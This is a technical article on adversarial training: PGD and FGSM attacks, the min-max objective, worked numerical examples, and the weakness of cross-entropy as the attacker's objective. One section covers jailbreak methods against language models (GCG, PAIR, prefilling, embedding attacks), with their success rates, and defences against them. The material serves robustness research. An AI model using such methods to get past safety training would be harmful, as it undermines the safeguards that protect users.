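# Adversarial training with cross-entropy-maximising attacks: how the worst-case perturbation is found and where the method fails

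## Adversarial perturbations and training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training fits a classifier, most often a neural network that labels images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the label it receives. During training, an attack algorithm searches within a small allowed distance of each image for the alteration on which the network does worst, and the training algorithm then updates the network's weights on the altered images. In the standard version, "worst" means highest cross-entropy, which is also the loss that the update reduces. The method is a response to adversarial examples, which are natural-looking inputs that differ from a correctly classified real example by a small, carefully chosen change and receive a wrong label. The change can be invisible to a person. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013 and still study its causes;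 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent paper on it.

### Logits, cross-entropy and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input x and returns one of K labels. A 32 × 32 colour image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel, scaled here from 0 to 1. The classifier's weights, θ, determine how it turns these numbers into K raw scores, the logits $z_1$ to $z_K$, and it returns the label with the largest logit. Batra's deep-learning course at Georgia Tech, *CS 4803 / 7643*, starts with the simplest case, a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A deep network also produces logits, but computes them through many nonlinear layers.

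Take three classes, cat, dog and ship, and a photograph of a cat that produces the logits 2.0, 1.1 and −1.0. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 3.00 and 0.37, which add up to 10.76, so the probabilities are 0.687 for cat, 0.279 for dog and 0.034 for ship. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class y, $L = -\ln p_y$. The true class here is cat, so the loss is −ln 0.687 = 0.376. The loss would be zero if the probability of cat were 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

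A simpler measure of how safe the answer is is the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Here it is 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9. A negative margin means the answer is wrong. The ship's logit does not affect the margin as long as the dog's is larger, whereas every logit affects the cross-entropy through the sum in the softmax.

An attack needs to know which way to push each pixel, and the input gradient supplies this. It is the list of 3,072 rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes, with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient for the weights in ordinary training, computes this one too. By the chain rule, the entry for pixel value $x_i$ is

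$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\right)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the example the three brackets are −0.313, 0.279 and 0.034. Suppose that raising one particular value lowers the cat logit at a rate of 0.004, raises the dog logit at a rate of 0.006 and leaves the ship logit alone. The entry is then 0.313 × 0.004 + 0.279 × 0.006, or about 0.003. Raising that value increases the loss, though only very slightly.

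### The perturbation set and what fits inside it

The perturbation set, or ε-ball, contains every change δ to the input whose norm is at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images with 3,072 colour values each, researchers usually use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and set ε = 8/255. Image files commonly store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this ε lets a value of 120 move anywhere from 112 to 128. Lecture notes from MIT describe ε as a budget for each pixel. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so all 3,072 can move by eight levels at once.

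The limit of 8/255 is a convention. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) says that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, and treats the ℓ∞ ball as a natural but incomplete way to do this. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a stricter rationale, which is that 8-bit storage discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to one. That rationale doesn't cover a change of eight levels, which has to be justified by how the picture looks to people.

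Shifting each value by eight levels is enough to change the answer in the worked example. Assume that the classifier is linear, that each of the 3,072 values has an effect of the size given above, with the signs reversed for half of them, and that no value is too close to 0 or 1 to move. Shifting each value by 8/255 in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry then lowers the cat logit by 3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.004 = 0.39 and raises the dog logit by 0.58.

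| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, original image | 2.00 | 1.10 | −1.00 |
| Probability, original image | 0.687 | 0.279 | 0.034 |
| Logit, altered image | 1.61 | 1.68 | −1.00 |
| Probability, altered image | 0.467 | 0.498 | 0.034 |

The cross-entropy has doubled, from 0.376 to 0.760, and the logit margin has fallen from 0.90 to −0.06, so the model now classifies the cat as a dog. If each value had instead moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes would have largely cancelled, and the logit margin would typically have shifted by only 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in this way. They argued that in a space of many dimensions, many tiny changes that all move the output in the same direction add up to a large change, even if the model is not highly nonlinear.

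The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits tie. An input's distance from the nearest point with a different label is its input margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the formula for a linear classifier with two classes. For the ℓ∞ norm, the input margin is the logit margin divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences between the classes. For the cat and the dog, that is 0.9 / (3,072 × 0.010) = 0.029, or about 7.5/255, so the boundary passes just inside the ε-ball. The logit margin can change while the input margin stays the same. For example, multiplying all the logits by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger but does not move the boundary.

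Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Checking every candidate image is infeasible because, with 17 permitted levels for each of an image's 3,072 values, the number of candidates has 3,780 digits.

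### The objective, first with errors and then with cross-entropy

What a trainer wants is a classifier that makes few mistakes even when someone picks the worst change in the ε-ball for every input. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, take this goal as their starting point. In the notation used here it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta)\neq y\right]\right]$$

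The indicator is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The inner maximum is therefore 1 if any perturbation in the ε-ball causes an error, and its average over inputs is the fraction that an ideal attacker could make the model misclassify. One minus that fraction is the true robust accuracy, which cannot exceed clean accuracy because the ε-ball includes the zero perturbation.

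Gradient methods cannot work on this objective because the error count is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary. A small change to one pixel of the cat photograph might move the logit margin from 0.9000 to 0.8999, but the error count and its gradient both stay at zero, so the attacker can't tell which way to change the input. The trainer has the same problem with the weights, because a small change to them leaves almost every predicted label the same, and the count doesn't change until some input crosses the boundary.

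The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count, and cross-entropy is the common choice. For the trainer it comes with a guarantee, which is short enough to derive. If the classifier gets an input wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one. The two together cannot exceed 1, so $p_y \le 1/2$ and the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.693. The error indicator is therefore never larger than $L/\ln 2$. This holds at every point of the ε-ball, so it also holds for the maxima over the ball and for their averages:

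$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}[\text{error at } x+\delta]\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

If the average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.1, at most about 14% of inputs have an adversarial example anywhere in their ε-balls.

Cross-entropy replaces the error count for the attacker as well, and there the reason is convenience. The loss has a useful gradient at nearly every input, so the attacker can climb it. Putting it in both places gives the objective that defines standard adversarial training:

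$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Mądry and colleagues call the two parts the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches for the input change that gives the highest loss, which is the same task as attacking the network. The outer minimisation updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs, as in ordinary training. This is a zero-sum game because the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the trainer tries to lower.

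### How the formulation took shape

Researchers on spam filters and malware detectors had studied evasion for years before anyone applied it to deep image classifiers, and some had already posed learning against an adversary as a min-max problem. Their test-time attacks covered only linear classifiers and a limited class of others. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues introduced an attack that works on any classifier with a differentiable score. It takes gradient steps that make a malicious sample look more legitimate to the classifier, and whenever a step goes beyond a maximum distance from the original, it projects the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. They tested it on handwritten digits and on malware detection in PDF files, and found the PDF detectors easy to evade. They also argued that an attacker should aim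 for a confident mistake, because a defender could catch a sample just past the boundary by moving the decision threshold slightly. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year review of the field, extends the attack from two classes to many and distinguishes attacks meant to cause any wrong label from attacks meant to cause a particular one.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen wrong label, whereas Biggio and colleagues fixed a distance and looked for the most damaging change within it. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They report success on every sample they tried, in every network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes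 with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale reduced accuracy to zero. The network still classified 51% of images correctly under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable to a person. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the team had trained separately, some of them on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

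The same paper contains an early form of adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data, which brought a small MNIST network's test error on clean images below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. The improvement appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers as well as its input. L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments of this kind.

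Goodfellow and colleagues made the procedure faster with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). As in the worked example, it takes one step of size ε along the sign of the input gradient, so it needs only one gradient computation. They trained an MNIST network on an equal blend of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM-perturbed ones, with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the rate at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from the direction of the changes. However, the 17.9% was measured only against the attack used in training, and a more thorough search of the same ε-ball could well find perturbations that cause more errors.

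Goodfellow and colleagues had remarked in passing that their procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error. Mądry and colleagues made this the definition of the task. They traced the min-max objective back to the statistician Abraham Wald and to robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case within a stated set of possibilities. They treated existing attacks as more or less thorough attempts at the inner maximisation, with FGSM taking a single step and projected gradient descent (PGD) a series of smaller ones. Most earlier defences had aimed at particular attacks. The min-max objective gave defences a fixed target, because a low worst-case loss rules out every attack within the ε-ball.

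### Two questions about the attack

Because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error count, as derived above, a trainer who lowers it also brings the errors down, but an attacker who raises it does not necessarily cause more errors. With three or more classes, an altered image that is still classified correctly can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one. Robey and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw in the standard formulation, and the argument reappears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes their paper.

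Gradient ascent may not find the perturbation that maximises the loss. For the linear cat classifier, one signed step reaches the exact worst case. But a deep network's loss is not concave in the input. It can have many separate peaks inside one ε-ball, and flat stretches where the gradient gives little guidance. Biggio and colleagues had already warned that their descent could stop at such a point without evading the classifier. Mądry and colleagues were more hopeful, because in their experiments PGD reached similar loss values from many starting points. The trainer's guarantee holds only for the true maximum. If the search stops short of it, the network trains on perturbations that are too weak, and a test with the same search will overstate its robustness.

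## Running the standard attack: projected gradient ascent on cross-entropy

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the input gradient after each small step, so unlike FGSM it can change direction as the gradient changes. Despite the method's name, attackers use it for gradient ascent, to increase the cross-entropy. Researchers have usually used PGD for the inner maximisation since Mądry and colleagues adopted it in 2017.

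### The training loop

Standard adversarial training repeats these steps for every batch of images:

1. Take a batch of images x with their labels y, and hold the weights θ fixed.
2. Choose a random start. For each colour value, draw a change between −ε and ε, and cut the result back to the valid range from 0 to 1 if necessary. The changes together form δ.
3. Run the network on x + δ (a forward pass), compute the cross-entropy, and backpropagate to the input (a backward pass) to get the input gradient.
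4. Move every entry of δ by the step size α in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
5. Project. Cut any entry of δ beyond ±ε back to that limit, then cut any colour value of x + δ outside the range from 0 to 1 back to that range.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken K steps.
7. Run the network on the final x + δ, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

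Written as a formula, with Π for the projection, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

FGSM starts at the clean image and takes one full-size step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Projection under the ℓ∞ norm takes little computation because the ε limit and the valid pixel range apply to each colour value separately. With ε = 8/255, a value of 250 on the 0-to-255 scale may move anywhere from 242 to 255. If a step takes it to 257, the projection returns it to 255 and leaves the other 3,071 values unchanged.

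Step 7 treats δ as a constant. In fact δ depends on the weights, since different weights would have given the attack different gradients and led it to a different δ. A trainer could account for this by differentiating through all K attack steps, but the usual implementation does not, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Danskin's theorem justifies treating δ as a constant when δ is the true maximiser, which gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find.

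### Why the step uses only the sign of the gradient

Write g for the input gradient. For a small step δ, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

If the step may change each value by at most α, each term $g_i\delta_i$ of the sum is at most $\alpha|g_i|$, and it reaches that limit when $\delta_i = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Choosing every entry this way gives a total of $\alpha\sum_i|g_i|$, which is α times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. No other step of the same ℓ∞ size raises the linear approximation by more, so the sign step is steepest ascent under that norm.

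The attack uses only the signs of the gradient entries, not their sizes, so a value that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot. Under the ℓ∞ norm, once one value has moved by α, moving all the others by α does not make the step any larger. Using the sign also keeps the step the same length when the gradient is very small, as it is for images that the network classifies with high confidence.

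Under the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary straight-line length of δ, every change uses up some of the budget. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality when δ points along the gradient. The steepest step of length α and the projection that follows it are therefore

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

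The ℓ2 projection scales down the whole perturbation instead of clipping individual entries. Zhao uses Hölder's inequality to derive the steepest step for any ℓp norm, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a common ℓ2 budget is 128/255. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, this budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 in each, but an attack can also concentrate it and change a few values by much more than the 8/255 that the usual ℓ∞ ball allows.

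### A linear classifier, where one step is exact

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a linear classifier needs only one score, $s = w\cdot x + b$, the difference between the two logits. It predicts +1 when s is positive. The softmax gives the true class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-ys})$, so the cross-entropy is

$$L = \ln\left(1+e^{-ys}\right)$$

This loss rises whenever ys falls, so the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is also the one with the lowest ys. A perturbation changes ys by $y\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term is at least $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The worst case over the whole ball is therefore

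$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\left(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\right) = y\,(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

For example, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the input x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 has a score of 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a loss of ln(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.201. For simplicity, inputs here can take any real value. With ε = 0.3, the attacker lowers the first coordinate, because its weight is positive, and raises the second, because its weight is negative. The altered input (0.7, 0.8) has a score of 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, which is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 lower, and a loss of 0.437. The prediction is still correct, and since this is the worst point in the ball, the input has no adversarial example at ε = 0.3. The attacker would need an ε of 0.5 to bring the score to zero.

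PGD, starting at δ = (0.1, −0.2) with steps of 0.1, reaches the same point more slowly. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so each step subtracts 0.1 from the first entry and adds 0.1 to the second. After four steps, δ is (−0.3, 0.2). The fifth step takes it to (−0.4, 0.3), and the projection moves it to (−0.3, 0.3), where it stays.

An ℓ2 attacker with the same ε can lower the score by only 0.3 × √5 = 0.67, to 0.83, because the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball and excludes its corners.

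No search is necessary when training such a classifier. Substituting the worst case into the loss turns the whole min-max problem into a single minimisation:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\right)\right]$$

Each weight now adds a penalty of ε times its size, so it helps on a given input only if it adds more to the correct score than the attacker can take away. A deep network has no such formula, so its trainer has to search for the worst-case perturbation with an attack such as PGD.

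### Choosing the settings

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust networks to compare training choices. Their standard attack on CIFAR-10 is PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255. The table compares it with the recipes Mądry and colleagues used. "Total travel" is the number of steps times the step size, and a "pass" is one forward and one backward pass.

| Recipe | ε | Steps | Total travel | Passes per weight update |
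|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | 1.3 ε | 41 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 7 of 2/255 | 1.75 ε | 8 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 10 of 2/255 | 2.5 ε | 11 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 128/255 | 10 of 15/255 | 1.2 ε | 11 |

More steps bring the search closer to a peak of the loss, but each requires another pass through the network. Gowal and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond ten steps. They also warn against using fewer than seven, which often produces gradient masking, where the network's gradients misdirect or stall the attack even though adversarial examples still exist. The training loss then falls because the short search fails, and the trainer can't tell this from the loss alone. Training with a single step also risks a sudden collapse in robustness, known as catastrophic overfitting.

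The step size has to suit the number of steps. A colour value that starts at one end of its range needs a total travel of 2ε to reach the other end, and among the ℓ∞ recipes only PGD-10 allows that. In the seven-step recipe, a value that starts at −8/255 can get no further than +6/255. The MNIST recipe falls further short of 2ε, but its total travel of 0.4 is enough for most MNIST pixels, which are black and can only become lighter, by at most 0.3. Steps can also be too long, because a sign step doesn't shrink near a peak. The attack jumps back and forth across any peak inside the ball, and a larger α leaves it further from it.

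A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point and keeps the more damaging result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarts within a training batch, because the attack starts from a new point anyway the next time the same image is used. Restarts matter more in testing, where each image is evaluated only once. On their MNIST network, 40-step PGD left 93.2% of test images correctly classified after one run and 90.4% after 20 restarts.

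The training ε can differ from the test ε. Gowal and colleagues trained with larger values of ε but tested at 8/255. For the test, they used a sequence of three stronger attacks, each with 100 or 200 steps and five or ten restarts.

| Training ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |

The gain of one percentage point in robust accuracy is small but probably real, since ten training runs at 8/255 varied by only about ±0.23 points. Clean accuracy varied by ±1.2 points between those runs, so the table is weak evidence about how much a larger ε lowers it. The gain in robust accuracy shrank to less than 0.4 points with 500,000 additional images, which a separate classifier had labelled.

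The main drawback of training with PGD is the computing time. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image and update, while PGD-10 needs eleven of each. Over 200 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, that makes 110 million forward and backward passes instead of 10 million. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU v3 cores to train a network with 36 million parameters. A network with 267 million parameters took four hours to reach its best accuracy. The training time is therefore manageable for small images, but the factor of eleven applies to a network of any size.

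### How consistent the search is

Mądry and colleagues were hopeful about PGD because the loss it reached hardly depended on where it started. They took images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD at 20 uniformly random points in the ball around each image, and plotted the loss after every step. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final losses were close together, especially on CIFAR-10, and were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

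They then chose five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one until the loss stopped rising. The final losses again formed a narrow distribution, without outliers.

However, the runs ended at different points in the ball. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the expected ℓ2 distance between two random points in the ball is about 1.4, while opposite corners are about 3.5 apart. Along a straight line between two final perturbations, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, so a single gradient step from that image would have moved away from them.

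Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that a network that withstands PGD will withstand all first-order attacks, meaning those that use only input gradients. They argued that if 100,000 restarts find no peak much higher than the rest, other first-order attacks will not find one either. They compared this with cryptography, which guarantees security only against adversaries with limited computing power. They also acknowledged that isolated peaks with a much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely reach them.

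The experiment shows that PGD gives consistent results, but not that it gets close to the maximum. All the runs used the same algorithm and loss, so a weakness in either would lower every final value and still leave the distribution narrow. Later results count against the strong form of the conjecture. Gowal and colleagues tested a network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives misclassified images more weight. It kept 71.08% robust accuracy against PGD-20 but only 60.63% against their three stronger attacks, which are also first-order. The difference was smaller for networks from standard adversarial training, which scored 53.87% against a 40-step PGD attack on the logit margin and 50.80% against the stronger attacks. PGD is therefore a fairly good proxy for other first-order attacks on the networks that Mądry and colleagues studied, but not on every network.

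### The first results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean test images but only 6.4% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.3. After PGD training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

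Part of this success comes from the first layer, where the robust network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero until a pixel passes a threshold, so small changes to a pixel well below the threshold don't affect the rest of the network. This suits MNIST, where nearly all pixels are close to black or white, but natural photographs contain many shades in between. The team tried to build in the same features by hand without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

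The CIFAR-10 results were much weaker. The team trained a residual network (a standard deep architecture) and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard width, PGD training | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
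| Ten times wider, ordinary training | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Ten times wider, PGD training | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised the wide network's robust accuracy from almost zero to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. The network scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated its robustness by more than four points. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory".

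They expected larger networks to help, because a boundary that keeps whole ε-balls on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates only the images. Widening the CIFAR-10 network raised clean accuracy by eight points and robust accuracy by two. On MNIST, the smallest networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label, although the same architecture could learn to classify clean images. By 2020, Gowal and colleagues had reached 57.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, and 65.88% with additional training images. They combined a larger network with several other changes, including a different training loss and averaging of the weights over time.

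### The same loop inside language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nobody can change a token by 3%, so a prompt has no ε-ball in the sense used for images. The relevant attacks are jailbreaks, prompts built to make a model give harmful answers that its developers trained it to refuse. One well-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a request. It tries so many candidates that it is too slow to run at every training step. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives this slowness as the reason for moving the attack into the model.

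A language model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gradient ascent works on those numbers as it does on pixels. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) put an ℓ2 ball around each token's embedding in the prompt. They set its radius to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average embedding norm, depending on the model, and ran ten attack steps.

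The label needs a replacement too, because a harmful request has no single correct class. Their training data pair each request x with a harmful answer, $y^-$, and a refusal, $y^+$. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most probable:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token}\ i}\; \log p_\theta\left(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta\right)$$

Here E(x) is the sequence of embeddings. The weight update then makes the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable, by minimising

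$$-\log p_\theta\left(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta^*\right) + \log p_\theta\left(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta^*\right)$$

This attack lowers the loss on a particular wrong answer, whereas the image attack raises the loss on the right one, so the attacker and the trainer no longer share one objective. Since the second term can fall without limit, Xhonneux and colleagues weaken each term once it passes a cut-off. They also train on ordinary conversations, because a model can otherwise reach a low loss by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO replaces these conversations with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities.

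R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to produce one adversarial example, compared with 20 for the embedding attack. Over a whole training run, the difference was at least 299-fold.

It was not obvious that this training would help against real jailbreaks. If two token embeddings are roughly at right angles, the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length, far outside a ball with a radius of 0.1. Replacing a token therefore usually moves its embedding outside the ball, and adding tokens does not perturb the existing ones, so a low loss throughout the ball does not guarantee a low loss under either kind of attack.

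Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with GCG and two other jailbreaking methods. Every model became considerably more robust on average. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request until it works, succeeded on 10% of requests against their version of the Zephyr model and on 40% against the R2D2 version. It still often succeeded against two of the other models. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain. One model trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main test, but that test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

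In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also perturb the activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. They perturb only the prompt positions, at four layers spread through the network, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer. They compared the original Llama 3 8B with a version trained to refuse harmful requests and another that was also trained against perturbed embeddings and activations.

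| | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Prefilling means that the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Training with the perturbations lowered the success of all three attacks, but it also lowered the MMLU score by about two and a half points and needed nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried the untargeted attack, which only makes the desired answer less likely, as in the image loop. Training with it worked about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. They still found prompts by hand that broke the Llama 3 model.

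The settings resemble those for images. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses this kind of training as a baseline for its own defence, runs 16 PGD steps within an ℓ2 limit of 6.0. It makes four weight updates for each attack, whereas the image loop makes one, so the computation for each search is spread over more updates.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) give a first theoretical account of why embedding attacks carry over to text. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper bound on its error under attacks on the input itself. The bound falls as the radius of the embedding ball used in training grows. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly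 the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the spread of these values, which gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness in tests with six language models and six jailbreaks. The proof covers only the simplified model, so the evidence for real language models remains experimental. Some researchers also include some real text attacks in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such method, MixAT, improves on embedding attacks alone with a comparable running time.

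## When the highest cross-entropy is not a misclassification

An attack that always finds the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy in the ε-ball can still return an image that the network classifies correctly, even though the same ball contains one that the network misclassifies. More steps or restarts would not help, because the attack has already found the maximum. The failure comes from the objective and occurs only with three or more classes.

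### An upper bound helps the trainer but not the attacker

Robey and colleagues criticise the standard formulation because the attacker maximises cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the error indicator. Lowering this bound during training limits the error, but an attack can raise it without causing a misclassification. Maximising a lower bound would work better for the attacker, because the indicator must be 1 once its lower bound exceeds zero. They conclude that the attacker and the trainer need different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

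Their first example compares two possible outputs for the same image. The table shows the calculation for ten classes and an offset of 0.01 from an exact tie.

| | True class | Second class | Each of the other eight | Predicted label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Correct | 2.21 |
| Output B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 | Wrong | 0.71 |

If one ε-ball contains an image that produces A and another that produces B, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy returns the first, which is classified correctly, and misses the misclassification in B. This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. In A, that probability is 0.11, and the remaining 0.89 is spread so evenly over the other nine classes that none is more probable than the true one. As the number of classes K grows and the true class's lead shrinks, the loss of A grows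 like ln K, while the loss of B stays near ln 2.

This example shows how the loss ranks two outputs, but not that any classifier produces both within one ball. Robey and colleagues show that with a second example, which uses an actual classifier. The example is easier to follow with the gradient written in a different form.

### Wrong classes that cancel in the gradient

The input gradient of the cross-entropy is the sum over all classes of $(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y])\nabla_x z_k$. The true class contributes $-(1-p_y)\nabla_x z_y$, and $1-p_y$ is the total probability of the wrong classes. Distributing that term among the wrong classes gives

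$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x\left(z_j - z_y\right)$$

Each term on the right points in the direction in which one wrong class gains fastest on the true class. An attack on cross-entropy follows the average of these directions, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes. When one wrong class has most of the weight, the attack moves the input towards that class. When several have similar weights but different directions, the directions partly cancel, and the attack can move the input between those classes without reaching any of them.

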